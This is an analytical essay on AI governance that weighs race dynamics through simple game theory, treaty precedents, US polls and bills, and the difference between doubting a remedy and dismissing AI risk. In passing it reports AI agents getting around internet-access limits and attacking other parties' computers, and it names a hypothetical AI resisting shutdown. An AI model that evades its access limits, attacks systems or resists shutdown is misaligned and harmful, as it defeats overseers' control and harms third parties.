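If L is 10, the switch comes at r = 10%. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone racer gets 3.5 and both sides are tempted to cheat. An expert who puts it at 20% sees an assurance game, in which a lone racer gets only 2. Even if they agree about everything in American and Chinese politics, their disagreement about risk will lead the first to call a treaty infeasible and the second to think it could hold.

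But governments act on their own estimates of the risk, and an expert who fears AI can't assume that they share that fear. If Washington put the risk at 20% and Beijing at 5%, Beijing would race regardless, and Washington's best reply would be to race too. Trump seems closer to the low figure. In November he told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that the United States would oppose any global regulation of it, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

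Frightened players also need to trust each other. Compared with racing, slowing gains rL − 1 if the other player slows and loses 2 if the other races. If p is the chance that the other slows, slowing is the better bet when

p > 2 / (1 + rL).

With L at 10, a player who puts the risk at 20% should slow only if at least 67% confident that the other will. At a risk of 50%, 33% confidence is enough. Amodei gives a one-in-four chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and if all of that danger came from racing, the required confidence would be 57%. The exact numbers mean little because the payoffs are invented, but the game shows that someone can, without contradiction, fear a race, doubt that China would slow, and keep racing. Verification matters in this game because it gives each side reason to be more confident that the other will slow.

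### Would states sign if they understood the threat?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think fear would be enough to make nations accept a ban on superintelligence. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page titled "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?" answers, "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that leaders who realised a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, would have no reason to rush to build one. They point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. They suspect that people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies. They concede that some state might take that gamble.

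If L, the loss from a disaster, is 10, a 5% risk produces a prisoner's dilemma. But 10 is a low value for the loss from extinction when winning the race is worth 4. If L is 100, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a 1% risk, so leaders who saw a 5% risk would prefer to slow together. The claim therefore depends on both how likely leaders think a disaster is and how much weight they give it. A president who expects any catastrophe to come after leaving office may give it little weight.

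The claim is weakest at intermediate levels of risk. Leaders who put the risk at 20% understand that racing is dangerous but will still race if they expect their rival to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that catastrophe is nearly certain, and they can reply that the problem disappears at that level of risk, since a racer who destroys the world wins nothing. The simple game awards the prize even when a catastrophe follows. If players collect it only when there is no catastrophe, the advantage of racing against a racing rival falls from 2 to 2(1 − r), which is close to zero when r is close to 1.

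Sceptics reply that leaders will never become that certain. *If Anyone Builds It* also treats whether they will as an open question. A leader could understand the arguments and still think the risk is low, since some researchers who know them well put it at a few per cent. Critics add that nuclear treaties came after Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapon could do, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to come before anyone had built it.

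Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a coalition of convinced powers could threaten the unconvinced state, with force if necessary. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. In the game, a penalty greater than 1 − rL on a lone racer makes mutual slowing stable. At a 5% risk, a penalty of just over half a point would be enough. Such a threat might work against a small state whose secret project the coalition had found. It is much less plausible against the United States or China, and one of those would probably have to lead the coalition.

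### What the game leaves out

The game assumes two equal players who choose once between two options and value the outcomes in the same way. It also assumes that slowing removes all the danger and that one racer creates as much danger as two. Several of these assumptions favour the pessimists.

A player who slows alone gets zero in this game. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese labs stay close by following American work, the United States would keep much of its lead after slowing. If it therefore got 2.5 instead of zero for slowing alone, slowing would beat racing by half a point even if China raced, and once rL was above 1, the United States should slow whatever China did.

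Two racers may also be more dangerous than one, since each has less time for safety work. If a second racer adds enough risk, a player should stay out of the race even when the other is in it. With L at 10, the added risk would have to exceed 20 percentage points.

Repetition also helps, because players can punish a cheat by racing in every later round. At a 5% risk, this threat sustains mutual slowing if players value each round at least a quarter as much as the one before it. But if the first to build superintelligence wins permanently, there is no later round in which to punish a cheat. Experts who disagree about how decisive a lead in AI would be should therefore also disagree about whether repetition can sustain a treaty.

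In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. The paper lists five conditions that together produce a coordination failure: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff for defecting whatever the others do, a worse result for all if everyone defects, and obstacles to enforcement. Dasdan finds all five in AI development and judges coordination harder than it was for nuclear weapons. However, the third condition holds in the game above only while rL is below 1, so a reader who thinks the danger is large has reason to reject it. Dasdan's main empirical case is the escalation from dozens of drones a month to thousands in the Russia-Ukraine war. Those two countries were already fighting, so the case is weak evidence about rivals at peace.

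Companies play a similar game, with more players and immediate profits. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its listing for the year while it worked on safety. Laws can change these payoffs. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A company that would have to pay for the damage has more reason to slow down, even if its rivals do not.

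### Nuclear weapons, CFCs and recombinant DNA

Precedents show what people did when they faced similar choices. Advocates and critics both tend to cite the cases that suit them, so it helps to ask why the parties in each case agreed and whether the same reason exists for AI.

Critics of an AI treaty often start with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Free Beacon opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* counts five recognised nuclear states when the treaty was ratified and four more since. It argues that American power did more than the treaty to limit the spread, because most allies went without the bomb expecting the United States to defend them. It adds that Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain, and that South Korea and Japan are now reconsidering for the same reason.

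Nine nuclear states is still far fewer than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. If American guarantees kept the number low, then a powerful state can get others to give up a weapon by offering something they value more. That could help with countries that want access to AI, but the United States has no comparable guarantee to offer China.

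The closer parallel for those two countries is the arms control Amodei cites between the United States and the Soviet Union, which first capped their long-range missiles in 1972. Both kept their nuclear deterrents, so this supports his proposed speed limit better than it supports a ban. The cap also came almost 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and few people who fear superintelligence think they have that long.

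The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the three precedents. It phased out CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, notes that all 197 countries joined and that emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. But the incentives were unusually good. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. Cass Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the American government expected to gain far more than it spent even if no other country cut CFCs, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

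The Montreal Protocol's negotiators gave countries with less to gain other reasons to join. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund later paid poorer countries' costs of complying. AI negotiators could copy both ideas, for example by denying advanced chips to countries outside an agreement. Frontier AI would be harder to replace than CFCs were, although MIRI's draft treaty would at least let people keep using existing models.

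In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create dangerous microbes. Berg later wrote that researchers had universally observed the moratorium. It lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists replaced it with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

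The moratorium shows that researchers can stop risky work without a law or a treaty when the stop is short and they have planned how to end it. Hardly anyone was making money from the technology yet, and most of biology carried on. The people who asked for the halt were doing the research themselves, whereas the 2023 call for a six-month AI pause came mostly from people who did not run the leading labs. The 2026 calls for pacing are closer to Berg's letter in this respect, because they come from the people who run the labs.

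| | Nuclear arms control | Montreal Protocol | Recombinant DNA moratorium | Slowing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties gave up | Extra missiles, or the option of building a bomb | Chemicals with substitutes | Some experiments, for about seven months | A faster rate of progress, or progress itself |
| Civilian value | Separate from the weapons themselves | Replaceable | Mostly in the future | Large and growing |
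| Money at stake | Military contracts | One line of business | Very little | The main business of several large companies |
| Ease of hiding violations | Hard for missiles and tests, easier for warheads | Fairly hard for large-scale production | Easy | Hard for huge data centres, easy for new algorithms |
| Evidence of harm beforehand | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The ozone hole | None | Serious incidents, but no global catastrophe |

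Critics most often point to three differences between AI and missiles: AI has civilian as well as military uses, companies profit from it, and violations are easier to hide. The first two are strong objections to a ban. A missile cap deprives the public of nothing, while a ban on better AI would also delay medicines and useful software. PauseAI once argued that AI would be easier to restrict than earlier technologies because few companies would lobby against a pause. That is hard to believe when AI companies are preparing record stock market listings.

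The evidence on concealment is more mixed. Satellites can find the largest data centres, so Dasdan goes too far in treating verification as impossible. People have also cheated on successful treaties. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Scientists could detect this cheating because the gas reaches monitoring stations around the world, but a new algorithm leaves no such trace.

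PauseAI's list of precedents includes the Biological Weapons Convention, signed by 185 states, but omits that the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining. The convention had no inspectors. Signatures show only that governments were willing to sign, so a claim that they complied needs separate evidence.

### From a poll answer to a law

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times on 8 October 2026 (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*), 64% held this view, while 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

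But these opinions are not new. In an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The institute campaigns for caution, and the question was different, so the two figures do not show a decline. Still, a large majority already wanted a slowdown three years ago, and Congress has passed no binding law on frontier AI safety since, which suggests that a poll majority alone is a poor predictor of legislation.

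One reason is that people want conflicting things. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI, very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A politician could quote that poll for or against nearly any proposal. PauseAI cites surveys in which almost 70% supported a pause. Support for a pause may be higher than support for a stop simply because a pause sounds temporary.

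People also disagree about who should act. In a December 2025 survey reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About four in ten respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue. A legislator who shares the public's worry may therefore find no majority for any particular regulator.

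Voters may now care more about AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress in November, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. This is better evidence of political pressure than a poll question about speed, because it concerns how people voted. But the exit poll combined AI with data centres, and some respondents may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

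The same law firm notes that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that includes protections for electricity customers from data-centre costs. So a divided Congress can act on a problem that AI causes, although the vote was procedural and the bill would not require anyone to slow AI development. Lau and colleagues report that the House's Republican speaker and Democratic leader also agree on adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. Politicians who see AI as a race can support those restrictions without wanting anyone in America to slow down.

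Bills that would slow AI now exist, though none did a year ago. Hashim and colleagues compare three, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting officials limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

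The SAFE AI Act has one sponsor and is far from becoming law. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 56 seats, will need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be around the end of 2028 if Trump signed it in June 2027. Someone who doubts that government can act in time could therefore be right even if the bill passes.

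### Checking old predictions against 2026

A prediction can be tested fairly if its author made it before the event and said clearly enough what would happen. Several sceptical predictions meet that standard. In July 2024, TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* called federal AI legislation unlikely any time soon. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, published on 16 September, that the chance of action before the midterms had essentially gone. Other experts cited earlier also made claims that can now be checked against events.

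| When | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | TIME: federal AI law unlikely any time soon | Correct so far for frontier AI safety |
| Early 2025 | RAND's panel: comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years | Too early to tell |
| January 2026 | Amodei: substantially slowing AI is untenable | No general slowdown, but he now proposes one |
| September 2026 | Everett and Gold: almost no chance of action by Congress before the midterms | Correct |
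| September 2026 | Wachter: the cooperation needed for a slowdown is "highly unrealistic" | The United States and China are talking, but not about slowing down |

The sceptics have predicted well, especially about Congress, but their record on companies is worse. Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", and in February 2026 the newsletter Transformer ran the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". That month Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

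Six months later both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused some of their training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

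These pauses disprove the claim that a company will never stop while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that companies could sustain a slowdown. Each company chose what to stop and could decide when to restart, and OpenAI was responding to failures of its own agents. A company whose agents have attacked someone else's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and further attacks if it carries on. The two-player game leaves out these risks. Anthropic's revised pledge fits the game better, because it makes a pause depend on how close the competitors are.

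States have also acted where Congress has not. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but signed SB 53, a transparency law, a year later. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will matter well beyond the state. Illinois has adopted a law on audits, a measure RAND's panel had rated among the least promising. These laws show that the political obstacles differ from one American government to another, though neither law creates a national requirement.

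The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI, so anyone who predicted that they would refuse was wrong, but the prediction that they would not limit their own progress has been right so far. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and Xinhua's, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

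The White House Accord is similarly ambiguous. Six companies signed a common set of commitments, which many people would have thought unlikely a year earlier, but the accord is voluntary. CNA reports that the signatories have since committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If they miss that date, it will support the claim that companies promise more than they deliver.

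Advocates and sceptics can both use such a record unfairly. An advocate can list the pauses, the state laws and the dialogue and conclude that sceptics are always wrong, while a sceptic can list the bills that died. Most bills fail, so the sceptic's list will nearly always be longer, and someone who always predicts failure will look well informed without knowing anything about AI politics.

A few surprises do not refute a sceptic either. Suppose someone correctly gives each of 20 measures a 5% chance of adoption. If the measures succeed or fail independently, the chance that governments adopt at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Critics could cite an adopted measure as proof of the forecaster's bad judgement, but to test the forecaster fairly, they would have to check whether governments had adopted about one of the 20.

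Some current predictions will be easier to score. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP in December that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", because the public had become more engaged and several states had begun to pass laws. She and Steven Cohen, who expects a veto, could both be right, since lawmakers may reach a deal that Trump then rejects. Purser would be wrong if the new Congress never agreed on a bill, and Cohen would be wrong if Trump signed one.

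## Separating doubt about a proposal from dismissal of the risk

Steven Cohen predicts that Trump will veto whatever AI law Congress passes. This is a claim about Trump, and it would be just as good a forecast whether Cohen thought AI was harmless or expected it to kill everyone. But people who dislike regulation may take it as reassurance about the risk from AI, and people who want the law may accuse Cohen of complacency.

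### Four claims in one argument

The case for an AI governance measure usually consists of four claims:

- The risk is serious.
- The measure would reduce it.
- The measure is feasible.
- The measure is worth its costs.

The case needs all four claims, so a critic can defeat it by refuting any one. If nobody could carry out an AI treaty, the case for the treaty would fail, but the evidence that AI is dangerous would not change, just as a tumour can be dangerous even if a surgeon cannot operate on it.

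Someone who decides that a remedy is infeasible should usually become more worried. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% without a treaty and 5% with one. If she thinks the treaty has a 50% chance of happening, her overall estimate of the risk is 12.5%. If she then learns something that lowers the treaty's chances to 2%, her overall estimate rises to 19.7%, though her estimate of the risk without a treaty is still 20%.

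The four claims do affect one another. A greater danger justifies more burdensome measures, so a person who lowers their estimate of the risk may have to reconsider whether the measure is worth having. Governments that fear AI are also more willing to slow AI development together, so beliefs about the risk can change what is feasible. But neither connection makes a treaty's failure a reason to think AI is safer.

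### Critics who accept some of the danger

Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, gives two separate grounds for her opposition. She thinks a worldwide pause that achieves its supporters' goals will probably never happen. She also thinks such a pause would do more harm than good, because the global institutions enforcing it would make permanent tyranny too likely. So she would oppose a pause even if it were feasible.

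She disputes its effectiveness as well. During a pause, safety researchers could experiment only on models no more powerful than GPT-4. Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and produced theories that she thinks have aged badly. She also expects a pause to create the compute overhang that Alexander described. If the performance a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as she assumes, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. If the pause then ended all at once, capabilities would jump suddenly, and Belrose believes that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from jumps of this kind.

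She therefore takes the danger seriously and thinks a pause would add to it. She is more optimistic about gradual progress, partly because developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She also judged in 2023 that developers could already align GPT-4 quite well. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a reason to revisit that optimism, but it isn't evidence about whether ending a pause would cause a jump.

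*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is harder to place because the Princeton computer scientists who wrote it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, take different positions on different dangers. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. They expect organisations to reject a system that misreads instructions long before trusting it with important decisions. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem.

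Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the risk itself, but they don't dismiss it, because they respond to the arguments for it, and others can then respond to theirs. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the thesis that advanced AI will spread slowly. Some of the project's members have since written a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

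On deliberate misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that "the risk of bioweapons is real" but object to nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They call it infeasible to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, training is getting cheaper and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, and they suspect that nonproliferation can provide only a few months' delay.

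Besides doubting that nonproliferation is feasible, they argue that it would concentrate the market in a few companies, and that a flaw in one model could then affect every product built on it. They would rather invest in resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This could include screening orders for synthetic biology materials and helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software.

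Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their own remedy, resilience, also has a feasibility problem. It requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many institutions to act at once, and the US federal government, they observe, is not known for doing such things well. They answer that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. A supporter of licensing could say the same about enforcement, so a fair comparison would assume equally competent officials in both cases.

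Others can support their policy without sharing their view of the danger. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects their account of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, because AI is so unusual that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

### What Washington and Beijing said

Trump came closer to dismissing the risk. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He gave no reason why they wouldn't happen. He also blamed a conspiracy, as Price (2026) reported in *Donald Trump says attempts to limit AI part of ‘sick conspiracy’*, but people's motives for voicing a fear don't show that it is unfounded.

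Even so, Trump's position was not purely dismissive. When a reporter asked later that Sunday whether he was minimising the risks, he replied, "I'm not downplaying", and he acknowledged a need for some regulation. His main argument against slowing down was that the United States could lose its lead over China. That is a claim about whether a slowdown is worth its drawbacks, and it needs an answer whether or not he is right about the danger. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made much the same argument without dismissing the risk. WSVN reports that he wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but also feared that the United States would lose its edge.

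In remarks quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global governance, and he called for all parties to develop AI together. He may sound as dismissive as Trump, but he did not say in these remarks that the dangers were imaginary.

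Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. These requests gave Beijing something else to object to, and the state-run newspaper Global Times accused him of packing the essay with "containment provisions targeting China", as The Korea Times reports in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

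Chinese officials also warn about AI. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has said that uncontrolled misuse could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* ("China responded"), a Bulgarian news report. Those are mostly dangers to the Chinese state, so his warning is weak evidence that Beijing shares Amodei's fear of losing control of AI. It does suggest that an American negotiator who answers the charge of "fearmongering" by trying to prove that AI is dangerous may be addressing the wrong objection. Beijing's stated complaint is that the United States is using safety to hold China back.

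### When people dislike the remedy

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this idea in four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about addressing the warming through government regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others read about a free-market approach, such as green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

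The effect is not limited to conservatives. The experiment on crime paired the problem of violent home break-ins with a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposal was for looser laws. Rode and Ditto (2021) note that the usual remedies for climate change involve government intervention, which conflicts with a preference for small government. Conservatives may therefore have more reason for solution aversion on climate change than liberals do.

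The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each, divided by party and by solution. If about 35 Republicans read each version of the climate text, the margin of error on the 33-point difference would be about 21 points in either direction, so the real effect could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 points. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* repeated earlier work on a related idea, that people resist environmental change because they want to see the existing system as fair, and found only weak support for it.

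Some of the effect may be reasonable. A Republican who sees a temperature forecast next to a proposal for a carbon tax may guess that the author is a political opponent and trust the forecast less for that reason. This reader would be judging the source, perhaps wrongly, and not necessarily denying the problem to avoid the tax.

Ordinary surveys cannot separate these explanations. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They point out that either belief might produce support, or opposition to the policy might reduce belief. Only an experiment that changes the proposed policy while keeping the evidence the same can tell the two apart.

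Researchers could run Campbell and Kay's experiment on AI. They could give two groups the same account of how humans might lose control of AI, then tell one group that the solution is a worldwide ban and the other that it is more money for safety research. If the first group rated the danger lower, the difference would be due to the proposed ban. But the result would not show which group was right about the danger. Campbell and Kay could compare their participants' answers with a scientific forecast, whereas AI researchers disagree about the chance of catastrophe by a factor of ten or more. A low estimate of AI risk is therefore much weaker evidence of motivated thinking than denial of global warming is.

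The bias could also work the other way. Someone who has long wanted to break up the large technology companies has a motive to believe that those companies are about to destroy the world. Expertise may offer little protection against such bias. According to *Reasoning about climate change*, Americans with greater numerical ability differ more along party lines about the climate, although this may be because they have read more of their own side's arguments.

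### Response scepticism and arguments for delay

Stuart Capstick and Nicholas Pidgeon distinguished two kinds of doubt in *What Is Climate Change Scepticism?* (2014), a study of the British public using discussion groups and a survey. Epistemic scepticism is doubt about climate change as a scientific and physical fact, while response scepticism is doubt that action to address it will have any effect. They found that response scepticism was more strongly associated with a lack of concern about climate change.

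The arithmetic of the treaty example would suggest the opposite, since a person who thinks the remedies will fail should be more worried. Perhaps people stop worrying about a problem they can't solve, or perhaps people who were never worried find it convenient to say that nothing works. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) note in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* that psychologists also disagree about whether a frightening message increases or reduces belief in climate change when it comes with a solution. An expert who tells an audience that an AI treaty is hopeless can reduce the chance of a misunderstanding by also saying how dangerous they think AI is.

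The distinction between doubting a proposal and dismissing the risk also applies to AI, but the association between doubt and low concern may not. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing were very worried, although they considered a slowdown infeasible for now. But people who sign such letters are unusually worried, so their views are not evidence of what the public thinks.

In *Discourses of Climate Delay* (2020), William Lamb and colleagues identified 12 arguments made by people who accept that climate change is real but use its difficulties to justify doing little about it. They sorted these arguments into four groups, each of which has a counterpart in the dispute over AI.

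| Group | Climate example | Similar argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting responsibility | Other countries emit more, so they should act first | China will not slow down, so the United States should not |
| Preferring solutions that change little | New technology and voluntary targets will be enough | Each company can manage safety on its own |
| Emphasising the downsides | Cutting emissions will hurt the poor | A pause would delay cures for cancer |
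| Surrendering | It is too late to prevent disaster | The technology is already out, so nobody can stop it |

Lamb and colleagues caution that these arguments often contain some truth and that people may offer them in good faith. That caution matters even more for AI, because nobody has established that frontier AI must slow down in the way that climate scientists have established that emissions must fall. An argument that only delays cutting emissions is easy to recognise as harmful, but if Belrose is right that an AI pause would make a sudden jump more likely, delaying the pause is safer.

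Identifying an argument as a familiar type also does not refute it. A supporter of pacing who calls "China will not slow down" a familiar excuse has given no reason to think that China will slow down. ChinaTalk's claim that Chinese labs depend on following American work does address the argument, because it bears on what China would gain if American labs slowed.

### Four tests for a speaker

Four questions help to find out which claim a critic is denying.

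1. *Would you support the measure if the obstacle were removed?* Someone whose only objection is feasibility should say yes. Belrose would say no to a pause, which shows that she has other objections and that better verification would not satisfy her.
2. *Which measure do you support instead?* Most people who think a danger is real want something done about it. They may also reject one kind of response and accept another. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports two experiments in which Americans' preference between adapting to climate change and limiting it depended on their party and on the wording.
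3. *Does your objection rule out every measure?* "Criminals will ignore the rules" would count against any law. An objection that applies to everything needs stronger evidence than one aimed at a particular proposal. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.
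4. *What would change your estimate of the risk?* A person who has considered the danger can usually name something, such as an AI system that resisted a shutdown outside a test. A person who would keep the same estimate whatever happened is not basing it on evidence.

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece that cites the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, grants that AI carries "immense risks" and says that supporters of a pause "have identified important problems", but concludes that their solutions "will not work". Those solutions are a treaty modelled on the nuclear one, which the journalist Sebastian Mallaby has proposed, and a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States.

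The answer to the first question differs for the two proposals. The piece's objections to the treaty are that Washington cannot offer other countries the guarantees that would make them comply, and that hackers have already used freely available models against Taiwanese government websites. Without those two obstacles, the argument would give no reason to oppose a treaty. The piece's objection to the bill is that it amounts to "unilateral disarmament". Meeting that objection would require getting other countries to stop building too, which would be a different proposal.

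As an alternative, the Washington Free Beacon piece proposes helping Americans stay ahead in finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. That is a real answer to cyberattacks, but the piece also accepts that automating some kinds of thinking could have effects as sweeping as the Industrial Revolution's, and it proposes nothing to address those effects.

On the third question, the piece claims more than its evidence supports. Near the beginning, it says that the ideas of "the AI safety movement cannot meaningfully reduce those risks", but its evidence concerns only agreements with rivals and limits on American computing power. The movement also proposes incident reporting, audits and liability for damage, and the history of nuclear weapons has little to do with whether those measures would work inside one country. The objection is therefore good against agreements with rivals and limits on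 computing power, but the piece doesn't support extending it to the movement's other ideas.

The piece does not answer the fourth question, because it contains no estimate of the risk and does not mention what would raise or lower one. This is only a minor flaw in a short opinion column about remedies. Overall, the piece is an objection to particular proposals that claims more than it shows, but it is not a dismissal of the risk.

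None of these questions can prove bad faith. A fatalist may sincerely believe that AI will destroy humanity and that nothing can prevent it, and so reject every measure and offer no alternative while taking the risk as seriously as anyone. Supporters can use the answers mainly to decide what to discuss next, since better chips will not persuade someone who fears tyranny.

### Calling every critic a denier

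Opponents of a measure may still see the danger it addresses, though its supporters can be tempted to treat them all as if they deny it. John Strand, the security firm owner, doubts that anyone can enforce a slowdown, but he finds the AI race frightening. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he compares the present to 1950, when the physicist Leo Szilard publicly described a cobalt bomb that could make the Earth uninhabitable in order to show where nuclear technology might lead.

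California's strict AI safety bill in 2024 also drew mixed opposition. Narayanan and Kapoor write that some opponents were self-interested companies and others were scholars and advocates for progress. In their experience, many in the second group believed that the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because the bill's justification would convince only people who already shared its premises. This objection concerns what a government may impose on people who reasonably disagree. A campaigner who mistakes it for denial of the risk will respond with more evidence of danger and leave the question of authority unanswered.

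Supporters who treat all critics as deniers of the risk also have no reason to listen to them, even though critics often know about obstacles that a proposal's drafters have missed. Someone might want a worldwide pause on AI development, think it unattainable for now, and oppose a weakly enforced version because they expect it to drive development underground. Such a critic could help write a better proposal.

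### Assuming that a remedy must exist

The opposite mistake is to argue that a remedy must be feasible because the danger is so grave. People usually make this argument implicitly, by saying that "failure is not an option" or that governments will "have to" agree. In doing so they replace a claim about what will happen with a claim about what is necessary, but a remedy can be necessary without being feasible.

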